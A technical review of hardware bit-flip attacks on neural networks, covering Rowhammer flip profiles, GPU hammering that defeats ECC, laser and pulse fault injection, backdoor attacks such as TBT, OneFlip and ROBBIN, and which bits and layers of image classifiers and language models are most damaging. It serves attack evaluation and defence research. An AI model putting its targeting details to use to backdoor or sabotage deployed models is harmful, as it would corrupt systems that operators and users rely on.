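Most published flip counts come from programs that edit a model's weights directly, so every bit the search picks will flip. Rowhammer gives an attacker far less choice, because few memory cells are weak enough to flip, and each of these normally flips in only one direction. The map of a memory module's weak cells and their directions is called its flip profile, and it differs from module to module. A flip count doesn't show how hard an attack would be on real hardware until someone has compared the chosen bits with such a profile.

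The comparison works page by page. The operating system allocates memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. It can put a page of the model into any free slot of physical memory, called a frame, but the bits keep their positions within the page. If an attack needs bit 5,000 of a page to change from 0 to 1, the page must be placed in a frame whose cell 5,000 is weak and flips from 0 to 1. If the attack needs to change two bits in the same page, a single frame must have weak cells in both positions.

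### The chance of finding a suitable frame

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, a paper that reached a conference in 2023, estimated how often such frames occur. They hammered 128 megabytes of DDR3, an older type of memory, for 94 minutes and found 381,962 cells that flipped, or 0.036% of the total. If the attack needs r bits in one page, the chance that at least one of N frames is suitable is

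P = 1 − (1 − q)^N, with q = n/S × (n − 1)/(S − 1) × … × (n − r + 1)/(S − r + 1)

Here S is the number of bits in a page, n is the number of weak cells in a frame, and q is the chance that one particular frame has weak cells in all r places. S and N are both 32,768 in this case, because 128 megabytes happen to contain as many pages as a page has bits. With the value that Tol and colleagues used, n = 34, the results are:

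- For one bit, q is 34/32,768, or about 0.001. Some 34 frames should be suitable, and P is practically 1.
- For two bits, q is (34 × 33)/(32,768 × 32,767), or about one in a million, and P is 0.03.
- For three bits, q is about one in a billion, and P is 0.00003.

These chances are too high for two reasons. First, the 34 is the count from one page, while the average is only 11.7 (381,962 flips over 32,768 pages). Second, the formula counts every weak cell as useful, although about half of them flip the wrong way for any given bit. With 5.8 usable cells per frame, P is still 0.997 for one bit, but it falls to about 0.001 for two and about one in ten million for three. Uneven profiles raise the chances for two or three bits, because most of the matches come from a few frames with many weak cells. Tol and colleagues used their estimate to set a working rule of at most one intended flip per page,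 and this rule holds with either set of numbers.

The result also depends on how much memory the attacker profiles. Profiling 16 GB would cover 128 times as many frames and raise the corrected two-bit chance to just over 10%, but it would take more than eight days at the speed of the original experiment.

Differences between modules matter even more. Tol and colleagues list averages for 14 DDR3 and 6 DDR4 chips that range from 1.05 to 109 flips per page, with 12 of the 20 below 4. At 1.05 flips per page, the formula gives a 65% chance that 128 megabytes contains a page where even one chosen bit can be flipped, or 41% if the flip must also go in the right direction. The real chance may be lower, because the averages appear to leave out pages without any flips (none of the 20 is below 1).

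### More flips can be the cheaper attack

Tol and colleagues designed a backdoor attack to flip at most one bit per memory page and compared it with older attacks that ignore this limit, such as TBT, which changes only the final layer. For each attack, they computed the full list of flips, then kept only those that their memory profile allowed. Success is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

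| Network and attack | Flips planned | Success with all flips | Flips the memory allows | Success with those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, TBT | 44 | 95.4% | 1 | 4.7% |
| ResNet-20, Tol and colleagues | 10 | 94.6% | 10 | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50, TBT | 543 | 99.98% | 1 | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, Tol and colleagues | 1,475 | 98.2% | 1,475 | 96.2% |

On ResNet-50, TBT needs 543 bit flips and the other attack needs 1,475, but only the other attack can make all of its flips on real hardware. TBT's flips all lie in one page, and no memory frame has weak cells in all those places. The other attack puts each flip in a separate page, so all of them are possible. At 0.4 seconds of hammering per flip, they take about ten minutes.

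The comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage. When an attack required several flips in one page, Tol and colleagues kept the one with the largest gradient and undid the rest. They did not rerun the search under the new rule, which a real attacker would do. The near-zero success rates therefore apply only to the old lists of flips, and the older methods might do better with new ones.

To summarise how realistic an attack is, the team proposed a "DRAM match rate":

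match rate = (matching flips / planned flips) × (1 − δ/S) × 100

For TBT on ResNet-20 this is 1/44, or 2.27%. The second factor is meant to penalise accidental flips (δ is the number per page), but it has almost no effect. Tol and colleagues measured about four accidental flips per target page with the hammering pattern they chose, which lower the rate by about 0.01%. A hundred per page would lower it by 0.3%. An attack can therefore have a match rate of 99.99% and still do a lot of unplanned damage.

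### One exact bit, 28 exact bits or any bit

Abumandour and colleagues compared the odds for attackers with different needs. Let p be the share of cells that can flip and m the number of frames profiled. When these chances are small, the chance of placing one exact bit is about m × p. For r exact bits in r different pages, it is about (m × p / r)^r. CoarseHammer, their own attack, accepts a flip at any bit of its target tensors. Its chance of landing at least one flip is

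P = 1 − (1 − p)^(m × L / C)

where L is the number of acceptable bits and C the number of pages they occupy.

In one gigabyte (262,144 frames) of very sparse memory, with 0.01 weak cells per million, the calculated chance that the memory allows one exact bit flip is 0.0026. For 28 exact bits, the average that the 2019 search needs on a ResNet-20, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. CoarseHammer's chance is between 0.948 and 1, depending on the network. Its advantage comes from the number of acceptable bits in each target page, which is about 1,100 for the lower figure.

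The figure for 28 bits is tiny largely because the formula reserves an equal share of the frames for each of the 28 pages, although any page could use any free frame. On memory with so few cells that can flip, the attack is hopeless either way. On the server that Abumandour and colleagues later attacked, 37.4 cells per million could flip. At that rate, equal shares give a chance of about 10⁻¹⁵ per gigabyte, while a free choice of frames gives 99.8%, or about 81% if each cell must also flip in the required direction. An attack that needs 28 exact bits in separate pages may well be feasible on that server.

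The simulated comparison in the same study has no such restriction, yet the exact-bit attacks still failed on the sparsest modules. The 2019 search chooses its bits without using the memory profile, so few of them can be flipped, and it reduced no network to random guessing on any of the four simulated grades of memory. *DeepHammer* and B3FA flipped the bits they chose, but the flips did too little damage. A study that reports only that an attack failed doesn't show whether the memory had too few suitable cells or the flips did too little damage.

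Abumandour and colleagues separate results that assume every flip succeeds, results that allow only the flips in a simulated profile, and results from a real server. The numbers differ considerably between the three. CoarseHammer's median of at most 24 flips assumes that every flip succeeds. On the server, with 32 prepared frames, an average of 2.5 flips per run landed in the target tensors of DenseNet121, and 125 to 130 landed in those of each language model. Once the attacker has chosen the frames, the number of flips depends on the physical memory. Some flips also landed outside the model's parameters, and fewer than 3% of runs ended in a crash.

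### Collateral flips

Hammering flips every weak cell in the affected frame that holds the right starting value, including those the attacker didn't want to flip. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how these collateral flips affect attacks that look excellent in theory. They profiled three DDR4 modules and found weak cells in 7.1% of the pages on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron and 60.9% on the Samsung. They then ran older backdoor attacks and their own on the same three profiles, with triggers of the same size and in the same place.

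OneFlip (2025), one of the older attacks, plants a backdoor in a 32-bit floating-point model by flipping a single bit. It worked well on the SK Hynix module against ResNet-20, which has an accuracy of 90.2% when undamaged. On the Micron module, its success rate was 83.2% and the model's accuracy fell to 77.7%. On the Samsung module, its success rate was 66.7% and accuracy fell to 64.2%, a drop of 26 points that would make the backdoor easy to notice. The damage is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results on exponent bits.

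VGG-16 lost more accuracy, falling from 93.3% to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% on the three modules, in the same order. The Micron module caused the largest drop, although the Samsung module has far more vulnerable pages, so the density of weak cells alone doesn't predict the damage. The reason for VGG-16's larger losses is unclear. Roy and colleagues attribute them to the network's size, which they say puts more weights in each page, but a 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 32-bit weights whatever the network.

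They also reran the attack of Tol and colleagues on 8-bit models. On VGG-16, the attack hammered 95 to 112 pages, with one intended flip in each. Hammering caused 539 flips on the SK Hynix module and more than 3,300 on each of the other two. Average accuracy hardly dropped, staying at about 92%, which again shows how much random damage an 8-bit model tolerates. The success rate was only about 63%, against the 91% that Tol and colleagues reported for this architecture. Unintended flips probably don't explain the gap, because the success rate was almost identical on all three modules despite a sixfold difference in the number of flips.

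Another possible explanation is the trigger. Roy and colleagues measured how often a trigger fools an undamaged ResNet-20 and found 49% for the 32-bit version and 62% for the 8-bit version. If OneFlip's trigger is about as strong, its flips account for only about 18 points of the 66.7% on the Samsung module. Roy and colleagues give no such figure for VGG-16, so the trigger may account for most of the 63% there. A study of a backdoor attack should report the success rate with no flips, so that readers can tell how much the hardware attack contributed.

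ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues designed, uses the flip profile from the start. For each page of the model, it tries candidate frames with all of their flips, wanted or not, and keeps the frame that most helps the attack while accuracy stays above a limit. On all three modules it reached a success rate of about 90%, with accuracy above 83%. A variant that ignored collateral flips when choosing frames could not exceed 50% success without losing more accuracy. The hardware constraint therefore weakened attacks designed without it but left ROBBIN largely intact. Testing a defence only against OneFlip on a dense module would make the defence look better than it is.

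A profile also depends on the hammering method. On the same modules, the number of flips in a memory row varied a lot between repetitions when hammering lasted 100 to 200 refresh cycles, and became stable only at about 500 cycles. Hammering with more rows at once produced more flips per page. A profile is therefore incomplete if the study names the module but not the hammering intensity.

### Hardware limits change

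Evaluators who account for flip profiles can make the opposite mistake of treating the weak cells known today as a permanent limit. Such limits can change quickly, as they have on graphics processors.

In 2025, *GPUHammer* reported eight bit flips in four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, or 16 per gigabyte, after about 30 hours of hammering per bank. It found none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. The team tested four of the flips on image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two hit the top exponent bit and reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to about 0.1% or less. The other two hit fraction bits and reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack did little to 32-bit models because none of the eight flips could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so those models' apparent safety depended on where the flips occurred on this one card.

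All eight were single-bit flips, which error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs. *GPUHammer* therefore concluded that ECC is an effective mitigation, with a reasonable slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning tasks.

A year later, Lin and colleagues, three of whom had also written the earlier paper, used a new hammering pattern on four cards of the same generation. They found 72,768 flips per gigabyte on the least vulnerable card and 377,552 on the most vulnerable, an A5000. The second figure is almost 23,600 times the 16 per gigabyte found on the A6000 in 2025, but that ratio reflects a change of card as well as a change of pattern. The old pattern already produced 658 flips in four banks of the A5000, or about 2,600 per gigabyte, which is about 160 times the 2025 figure for the A6000. The new pattern multiplied the A5000's count by 143. On the A6000, the old pattern produced only 22 flips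 when the team reran it, and the new one produced 2,602 times as many. These same-card factors are the ones to use when forecasting how far a hardware limit might move.

More flips also meant more flips close together, and these defeat ECC. With ECC switched on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the code detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected to a different wrong value without reporting an error. The detected errors were also dangerous, because programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take over the machine. They could test ECC on only one card, because the cloud provider that hosted the other three did not let customers switch it on.

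A 2025 evaluation that assumed attackers could not flip bits on cards with ECC would have followed the best evidence then available, but it would now be out of date. The negative results of 2026 may also become outdated. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of memory on each of several cards with other memory types or of a newer generation, including the A30 and the RTX 4090, and found no flips. They suggest that these cards may refresh threatened rows differently, so that only a more elaborate pattern would cause flips, or that the cards may not be vulnerable at all. Such a test can show only that the tested pattern had produced no flips by that date.

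### Lasers, pulses and glitches

An attacker with physical access to an embedded chip faces different limits, which a Rowhammer profile does not describe. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) surveys 17 earlier attacks of this kind on neural networks. In one of these, Dumont and colleagues (2023) aimed a laser at the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller while the processor was loading weights. The faults altered several weights and caused misclassifications. Ranking the bits by importance beforehand, as the Bit-Flip Attack does, produces more errors with fewer faults.

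Some faults, such as those in the laser experiments of 2021, can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit is 1 if the number is negative. The laser can therefore turn a positive weight into a strongly negative one, but it can't change the top bit of a negative weight. A simulation that flips bits in both directions lets the attacker change the top bit of negative weights too, which are roughly half of all weights.

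Many physical attacks never change a weight. In six of the 17 attacks, the fault made the processor skip an instruction, causing it to leave a loop early or bypass an activation function, for example. These attacks have no number of flipped bits to report, and a defence that checks only the stored weights would miss them. Electromagnetic pulses can either disrupt instructions or change weights. In one experiment in the survey, a pulse made a microcontroller leave a convolution loop early. In another, pulses corrupted the weights stored on a programmable chip and reduced accuracy by up to 40%.

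The survey rates the precision of five of the 17 attacks as "high". This means that the attacker can reproduce the change, which need not be small. In one of the five, the 2026 experiment by Breier and colleagues, a single pulse changed several percent of a memory chip's bits. A "high" rating therefore does not justify an attack budget of three chosen bits.

Published figures on cost and reliability need similar care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introductory survey of fault injection, estimate the price of equipment and the share of attempts that succeed:

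| Method | Equipment, US dollars | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clock or voltage glitch | 50 to 600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 4,000 to over 10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | 500 to over 50,000 | About 100% |

Each success rate comes from one cited experiment. In the same survey, Liu and colleagues also describe precisely timed clock glitches that were 100% reproducible and randomised ones that worked up to 75% of the time. Hommes and colleagues cite an electromagnetic attack on a commercial neural-network accelerator in which 21% of the injections succeeded. The rates depend on the target, how long the attacker has spent tuning the equipment and what counts as a success. The table's prices are more useful as a rough guide, but they leave out the cost of opening the chip's package, which a laser attack usually requires.

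### Writing down a hardware budget

Studies report the density of weak cells in different units, which makes it hard to compare their attackers. The table converts the measurements above to common units, taking a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.

| Memory | Flips per gigabyte | Weak cells per million |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000, *GPUHammer* | 16 | 0.002 |
| Sparsest simulated grade, Abumandour and colleagues | 86 | 0.01 |
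| RTX A6000, Lin and colleagues | 114,488 | 13 |
| DDR4 server, Abumandour and colleagues | about 321,000 | 37 |
| RTX A5000, Lin and colleagues | 377,552 | 44 |
| DDR3 module, Tol and colleagues | about 3,060,000 | 356 |

The highest density in the table is the 0.036% that Tol and colleagues presented as evidence that weak cells are rare. It is eight times the density of the worst graphics card. The table can't include Roy and colleagues' results because they report the share of vulnerable pages but not the total number of weak cells. Two modules with the same share of vulnerable pages could produce very different numbers of collateral flips.

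A hardware budget that others can reuse therefore has to contain:

- the memory type, the part number, the number of modules tested and whether ECC was on;
- the date, the hammering method and its intensity;
- how much memory the team profiled and how long it took;
- weak cells per million in each direction, and how they are spread over pages;
- how many intended flips the attacker may make in one page, and whether the results include collateral flips.

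An invented example shows the form: "In November 2026, we profiled one gigabyte of one DDR4 module without ECC, using a published hammering tool at 500 refresh cycles. The tool flipped 37 cells per million, about half in each direction. The attacker may choose any 20 frames, and all flips in them count." A reader in 2028 can replace the 37 with the best attack's rate at that time and check whether the conclusion still holds.

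Evaluators can do part of that work in advance by running the attack at several densities, as Abumandour and colleagues did with their four grades. The range should extend well above the present rate. Even a tenfold margin may be too small, since the rate on the same A6000 rose by a factor of 2,602 in about a year. The top of the range should be the case in which every flip succeeds, because no improvement in hammering can give an attacker more control than that.

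Pure simulation is enough for some questions. If the attacker can rewrite the model file, any bit can change, so editing the weights in a program is the same as carrying out the attack. Simulation also suits questions about the network, such as which layers or number formats are most sensitive, as long as researchers don't present the flip counts as a measure of how hard a real attack would be. For a defence, simulated flips that always succeed are a demanding test of resistance to chosen changes, but they don't test resistance to the unintended flips that come with them on real hardware. A defence that withstands 50 chosen flips may not withstand the 3,300 or more that the VGG-16 attack caused on two of the three modules.

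Claims that an attack is practical, takes minutes or needs fewer flips than a rival require hardware evidence. An evaluator can get this evidence without hammering a machine, by applying the attack's list of flips to recorded profiles of real modules, adding every collateral flip in the chosen frames, and testing the resulting network. This takes little more effort than an ordinary simulation and would have exposed OneFlip's problem on the denser modules. Recorded profiles are better than randomly scattered weak cells because random scattering misses any clustering, which affects both the chance of finding two bits in one page and the number of collateral flips. Three modules is a small sample, and with only one from each manufacturer, as in Roy and colleagues' study, an evaluator can't distinguish differences between manufacturers from differences between individual modules.

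## Choosing networks and number formats that support the claim

Much of this literature uses small image classifiers from two families, ResNet and VGG, and one dataset of small photographs, CIFAR-10. Rakin, He and Fan attacked such networks in 2019, along with larger ImageNet models, and Hector and colleagues used ResNet-20 and VGG-11 in 2022. In 2026, Roy and colleagues measured collateral flips on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, and Duan and colleagues tested ParDef on a ten-class ResNet-32. Four of the ten models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked that year classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

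Testing on the same small networks makes papers easier to compare, and a team can repeat an attack dozens of times on a network as small as ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights. But a language model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, over 100,000 times as many, along with a different structure and often a different number format. Structure and format both affect which bit flips do damage, so a result on ResNet-20 is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

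### Where the damaging flips fall

ResNet and VGG are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. Hector and colleagues recorded how many flips the 2019 search chose in each layer of VGG-11 and how much accuracy the network lost from them.

| Layers of VGG-11 | Share of flips | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 22.3% | 50.7% |
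| Convolution 2 | 15.4% | 25.6% |
| Convolution 3 | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| Convolutions 4 and 5 | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| Convolutions 6 to 8 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Fully connected layers | 12.8% | 2.0% |

A standard VGG-11 has 1,728 of its more than nine million weights in the first layer, so less than 0.02% of the weights received 22% of the flips and accounted for 51% of the damage. An average flip in the first layer reduced accuracy by about 15 times as much as one in the final fully connected layers.

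Errors in the first layer do so much damage partly because every later layer processes them and can enlarge them. Weight sharing probably contributes too. In a fully connected layer, each weight links one input to one neuron, and its gradient is a single product:

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = aᵢ × ρⱼ

Here aᵢ is the input value and ρⱼ is the error signal that reaches neuron j from the later layers. A filter uses the same weight at every position of the image, so the weight's gradient is the sum of one such product per position. The first layer of VGG-11 has 1,024 positions on a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. The network has shrunk the image to four positions, 2 by 2, by the last two convolutions, and only 2% of the flips were in these two layers.

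The pattern in ResNet-20 is less regular. Its first layer accounted for 21% of the flips and 24% of the damage, while the next six layers accounted for 28% of the flips and 49% of the damage, so a flip in those six did about one and a half times as much damage as a flip in the first. The last two convolutions accounted for 15% of the flips but less than 5% of the damage. Early layers matter most overall in both networks, but the damage per flip doesn't always fall from one layer to the next.

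The damage shares also depend on the order of the flips. A flip can only remove accuracy that the model still has, and the search continues long after the model has become useless. Layers that the search attacks first are therefore assigned the largest drops.

Hector and colleagues then attacked a fully connected network with four layers of 512, 256, 128 and 10 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. Its largest gradients are mostly near the output. In one version, all the flips were in the last layer. In another, trained with a higher learning rate, they were spread over the last three. Neither version had any flips in the first layer, which holds 71% of the weights. A defence that protected only that layer would therefore block none of the measured damage in this network, compared with about half in VGG-11.

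The comparison changes the task as well as the architecture, so it can't show which of them changed where the flips landed. Convolution alone doesn't seem to be the cause. With a convolutional layer added in front of the same network, the search still placed almost all its flips in the last layer, even though flips confined to the new layer did more damage. The layer where the search places most flips is therefore an unreliable guide to which layer is weakest.

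*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* provides evidence that larger convolutional networks are vulnerable in their early layers. Its attack, Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip per filter. In ShuffleNetV2, an ImageNet classifier whose largest weights are in its late layers, one such flip removed 93.9% of the accuracy. Five flips of the largest weights anywhere in the network removed 0.4%, and five in the last five layers removed 1.1%.

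### What an "8-bit" model contains

CoarseHammer tested single random bit flips in ResNet18. A flip in the high-precision part lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while the median loss from a flip in the 8-bit weights was zero. Abumandour and colleagues also measured how far the errors spread by counting the intermediate values that changed by more than 10%. The median share was 54% after a flip in the high-precision part and 1% after a flip in the 8-bit weights. A network adds a bias at every position of a channel, so one wrong bias alters the whole channel.

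Quantization therefore protects a model against flips that fall uniformly at random over its stored bits, and the protection depends on how few of those bits are high-precision. If the high-precision part holds a share h of the bits, the chance that at least one of k random flips lands there is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^k

Among the six convolutional networks in the study, h ranges from 0.2% to 9.7%. With 32 random flips, P is 6% for the network with the lowest h and 96% for the one with the highest. The latter is DS-CNN, a small speech recogniser, which random flips reduced to random guessing in 33.4% of runs. All six are 8-bit models, but median accuracy barely changed for most of the other five.

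For the four language models, h is below 0.04%, so 64 random flips hit the separately stored high-precision tensors in at most 2.5% of runs. But random flips reduced these models to random guessing in up to 12.5% of runs. Where the rate was 12.5%, most of the failures must have started in the supposedly 8-bit weight tensors.

The storage format is a likely explanation. These models use Q8_0, which stores a 16-bit floating-point scale with every 32 integers. About 6% of the bits in a "quantized" tensor therefore belong to floating-point numbers, and flipping an exponent bit in one scale changes 32 weights at once. Abumandour and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Gongye and Fei, which found that the scaling factors of quantized layers were single points of failure on a programmable chip.

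Lowering the precision of the weights further doesn't protect a network if its other numbers keep their precision. CoarseHammer reduced ResNet8 and ResNet18 to random guessing in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs when their weights had 6 or 4 bits. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rate was 96% in both a 6-bit and a 4-bit format.

The evidence on one-bit weights is mixed. In a 2020 study that Abumandour and colleagues cite, binary weights raised the number of flips that the 2019 search needed on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But when the DNL team attacked a binarized ResNet-18, three flips removed 61% of its accuracy and ten removed 96.5%. The networks and attacks both differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the larger number can't be generalized to all binary networks. For a fair test, researchers would also state whether any layer kept higher precision.

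A number format that makes a network less sensitive to faults can also make the remaining faults more likely to cause a wrong classification. Breier and colleagues summarise radiation tests by Libano and colleagues on a small digit classifier. The version with binary weights was about 39% less sensitive to faults than the 32-bit version, but the share of faults that led to a wrong classification was about 12% higher.

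### A sign flip means different things in different formats

DNL's choice of large weights depends on floating-point storage. In a trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the effect of changing one weight by Δw is roughly

ΔL ≈ ½ × H × (Δw)²

where L is the loss and H measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of that weight. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight turns w into −w. The change is 2w, which gives ΔL ≈ 2Hw², and the largest weights are the natural targets if H is similar across a layer.

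Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight always moves its value by 128 steps of the scale s, so ΔL ≈ ½ × H × (128s)², whatever the weight was before. This removes the argument for choosing large weights within one layer. The largest positive integer, 127 (01111111), becomes −1 (11111111), which leaves the weight close to zero instead of reversing it.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* leaves the number format behind one set of DNL results unclear. It prints a comparison with earlier attacks twice, once for 8-bit models and once for full-precision models, with the same figures for every network that appears in both. These figures can support a claim about how the attacks rank, but not a claim about 8-bit models.

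The most harmful bit also varies between networks. In a comparison of 11 full-precision image classifiers after ten flips, sign bits did clearly more damage than top exponent bits in six, exponent bits did more in four, and MobileNet-V2 was a tie. For EfficientNet-B0, the loss was 96% with sign flips and 37% with exponent flips. For ResNet-18, it was 71% with sign flips and 99.9% with exponent flips.

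To isolate the effect of the number format, a study has to keep everything else fixed, as Breier and colleagues did in their electromagnetic experiment. Comparing an 8-bit ResNet from one paper with a 32-bit VGG from another would mix the effect of the format with the effects of at least two other differences, the architecture and the experimental setup.

### Image classifiers beyond ResNet and VGG

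DNL's test of 48 ImageNet classifiers covers many more model families than most studies do. It includes vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from the others. The table gives the range within five families as a share of each model's original accuracy.

| Family | Models | Lost after 2 flips | Lost after 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 7% to 22% | 32% to 76% |
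| VGG | 4 | 54% to 91% | 89% to 99% |
| EfficientNet B0 to B5 | 6 | 0% to 50% | 22% to 99% |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 1% to 41% | 28% to 77% |
| Vision transformer | 5 | 80% to almost 100% | 66% to almost 100% |

Results for one member of a network family are poor evidence about the others, because the differences within a family can be as large as those between families. After four flips, EfficientNet-B3 had lost 99.7% of its accuracy and B4 only 1.6%. The study found no clear relation between a model's size and its vulnerability.

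The values listed for EfficientNet-B6 and B7 look approximate because, unlike those for the other models, they are all multiples of half a percentage point. The paper counts 43 models that lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips, but its per-model figures give 42. ResNet-50 may explain the difference, since one table gives it a loss of 52% after ten flips and another gives a loss of 99.7% after eight.

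The ranking of architectures depends on the attack, and these inconsistencies don't change that. With five flips chosen by the 2019 gradient search, ResNet-50 lost 99.7% of its accuracy, while the vision transformer ViT-B/16 lost only 30%. With five flips chosen by DNL, ResNet-50 lost 40% and ViT-B/16 lost over 99%. Researchers who used only the gradient search would conclude that the transformer is more robust, and with only DNL they would conclude the opposite. Claims about architectures therefore need testing with at least two attacks that choose bits in different ways.

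The network's task matters as well. In Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines objects, one flip in the part that extracts image features lowered the score for locating objects from 0.38 to 0.01. The same attack lowered YOLOv8-seg's score from 0.33 to 0.05. In one example, the damaged Mask R-CNN still outlined a dog correctly but gave it the wrong label. A classifier's accuracy could not distinguish that error from a failure to detect the dog.

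### Language models

Random errors and chosen flips are different threats for language models too. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied accidental errors in the parameters, activations and gradients of language models. Its defence, FlipGuard, protects exponent bits and fine-tunes the model to correct itself. FlipGuard reduced BERT's accuracy loss on the film-review task SST-2 by 9.27 and improved GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 by 36.35 points.

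Both results are differences, which are hard to interpret without the starting values. An improvement of 36 points is large if the damaged model's perplexity was 60 and negligible if it was 10,000. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019. The study supports a claim about accidental errors in models of that kind, but it doesn't test an attacker who chooses which bits to change.

The DNL team tested chosen flips in three recent reasoning models, using a fixed set of 50 mathematics problems. They searched for flips in either the first five blocks (groups of layers) or the whole model.

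| Model | Accuracy before | First five blocks only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78% | 2 flips, all accuracy lost | 7 flips, all accuracy lost |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 30 flips, 2.3% lost | 14 flips, all accuracy lost |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 94% | 32 flips, all accuracy lost | 87 flips, 93.2% lost |

The rule that early layers are the best target held for two of the models but failed badly for Qwen3-4B. A researcher who attacked only the first five blocks would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-4B resists sign flips.

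A 50-question test can reliably detect a collapse in accuracy but not a small change. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell from 78% to 0%, or from 39 correct answers to none, which rules out a true accuracy above about 6% after the fall with 95% confidence. Qwen3-4B dropped from 86% to 80% after 100 random sign flips, but that is a difference of only three questions and could easily be due to chance.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* also tested nine pairings of older text classifiers and tasks, and reports average losses of 70% to 83% of the original accuracy over 10 to 100 flips. These losses are odd because all three tasks have two possible labels. They imply accuracies between 15% and 27%, but always giving the same label would score about 50% on SST-2. The flips may have made the models use their learned features to give reversed answers, or the score may measure something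 other than plain accuracy. Until that is clear, the figures shouldn't serve as a measure of how vulnerable text classifiers are.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 128 subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only eight of them. The two flips that reduced the model to 0% were in one expert in layer 1 and one in layer 3. The model then kept repeating the same sentence, although one might expect a damaged expert to affect only the tokens that pass through it.

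This probably happens because wrong values for a few tokens of the question reach all later tokens through attention, the step in which each token draws on the ones before it. In a related run with a single exponent flip, the damaged expert handled 4.1% of the tokens. The output was gibberish from the first word, although the first several output tokens did not pass through that expert. This is only one example, and the flip also created a non-finite number, which a sign flip can't do, but the result suggests that sparse routing gives little protection.

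Mixture-of-experts models also differ from one another. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* is designed to prolong a model's answers by disturbing the experts most active when the model ends its text. On a news-classification task, disabling such experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lengthened the output by about 38,000%, while disabling the experts ranked highest across all layers lengthened it by 226%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ending behaviour is spread over several layers and the single-layer method works less well. The attack also has to flip a different kind of number in GPT-OSS-20B, because that model's router has biases, unlike the routers of the other models attacked with flips.

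The percentages, including the study's headline average of 5,912%, come from switching experts off by hand. They show what a perfect attack on the router could do, but the effect of bit flips has to be measured separately. The task also inflates the percentages. With output capped at 1,024 tokens, an increase of 38,000% is possible only if the normal answer is shorter than three tokens. Output of the same length would be a far smaller percentage increase for a model that normally writes a page.

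### Graph networks

A graph network processes data made of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and updates each node using its neighbours. In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether defences designed for convolutional networks work on graph networks. They used five-layer graph networks with 8-bit weights on six sets of molecules, with ten runs per set, and attacked them with the 2019 search and with an attack made for graph networks. The graph-specific attack makes the network give similar outputs for graphs with different structures.

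NeuroPots, one of the transferred defences, plants decoy neurons to attract the attacker's bit flips and restores their weights afterwards. It returned 5% of the networks exactly to their original state after 15 flips by the graph-specific attack, compared with 41% for Crossfire, the team's own defence. RADAR, the other transferred defence, is designed to set damaged groups of weights to zero, so it can't restore them.

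The gap is smaller on other measures. All three defences detected nearly every attack, and across all experiments Crossfire improved the quality of repaired networks by about 11% compared with its competitors. Crossfire sets the smallest 75% of the weights to zero before any attack. This makes exact repair easier because zeroing a damaged weight often restores its original value. The results show that a defence that succeeds on convolutional networks may not succeed on graph networks, but they cover only one graph architecture and one kind of data.

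### Matching the models to the claim

A study should vary everything over which its claim generalises, and its tests should include the case most likely to prove the claim wrong.

| Claim | Models and formats to test |
|---|---|
| "The attack can ruin an 8-bit ResNet-20" | That network in that format |
| "Convolutional classifiers are vulnerable" | Several families and sizes, with a larger task than CIFAR-10 |
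| "Neural networks are vulnerable" | Also a fully connected network, a vision transformer and a language model |
| "8-bit storage protects the model" | Chosen and random flips in every stored number, including biases, normalization weights and scales |
| "The defence works on any architecture" | All of these families, plus a network where its mechanism should fail |

How a defence works usually indicates which case is hardest for it. If it guards early layers, the hardest case is a network like Hector and colleagues' fully connected one or Qwen3-4B. If it checks the top bits of 8-bit weights, the hardest case is a flip in a bias or a scale. A defence that fails in its hardest case can still be useful if the paper limits its claim to the networks where the defence works.

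Showing that an attack can work takes much less evidence than showing that it always works. One broken model is enough to prove that it can, and one counterexample refutes a claim that a format or an architecture is safe. A team with a single graphics card can do either, and it can test more architectures by using published models instead of training its own. DNL needs no search, so testing it on another model takes little more computation than measuring accuracy before and after the flips. A few hundred test examples are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not to rank two models that differ by a few points.

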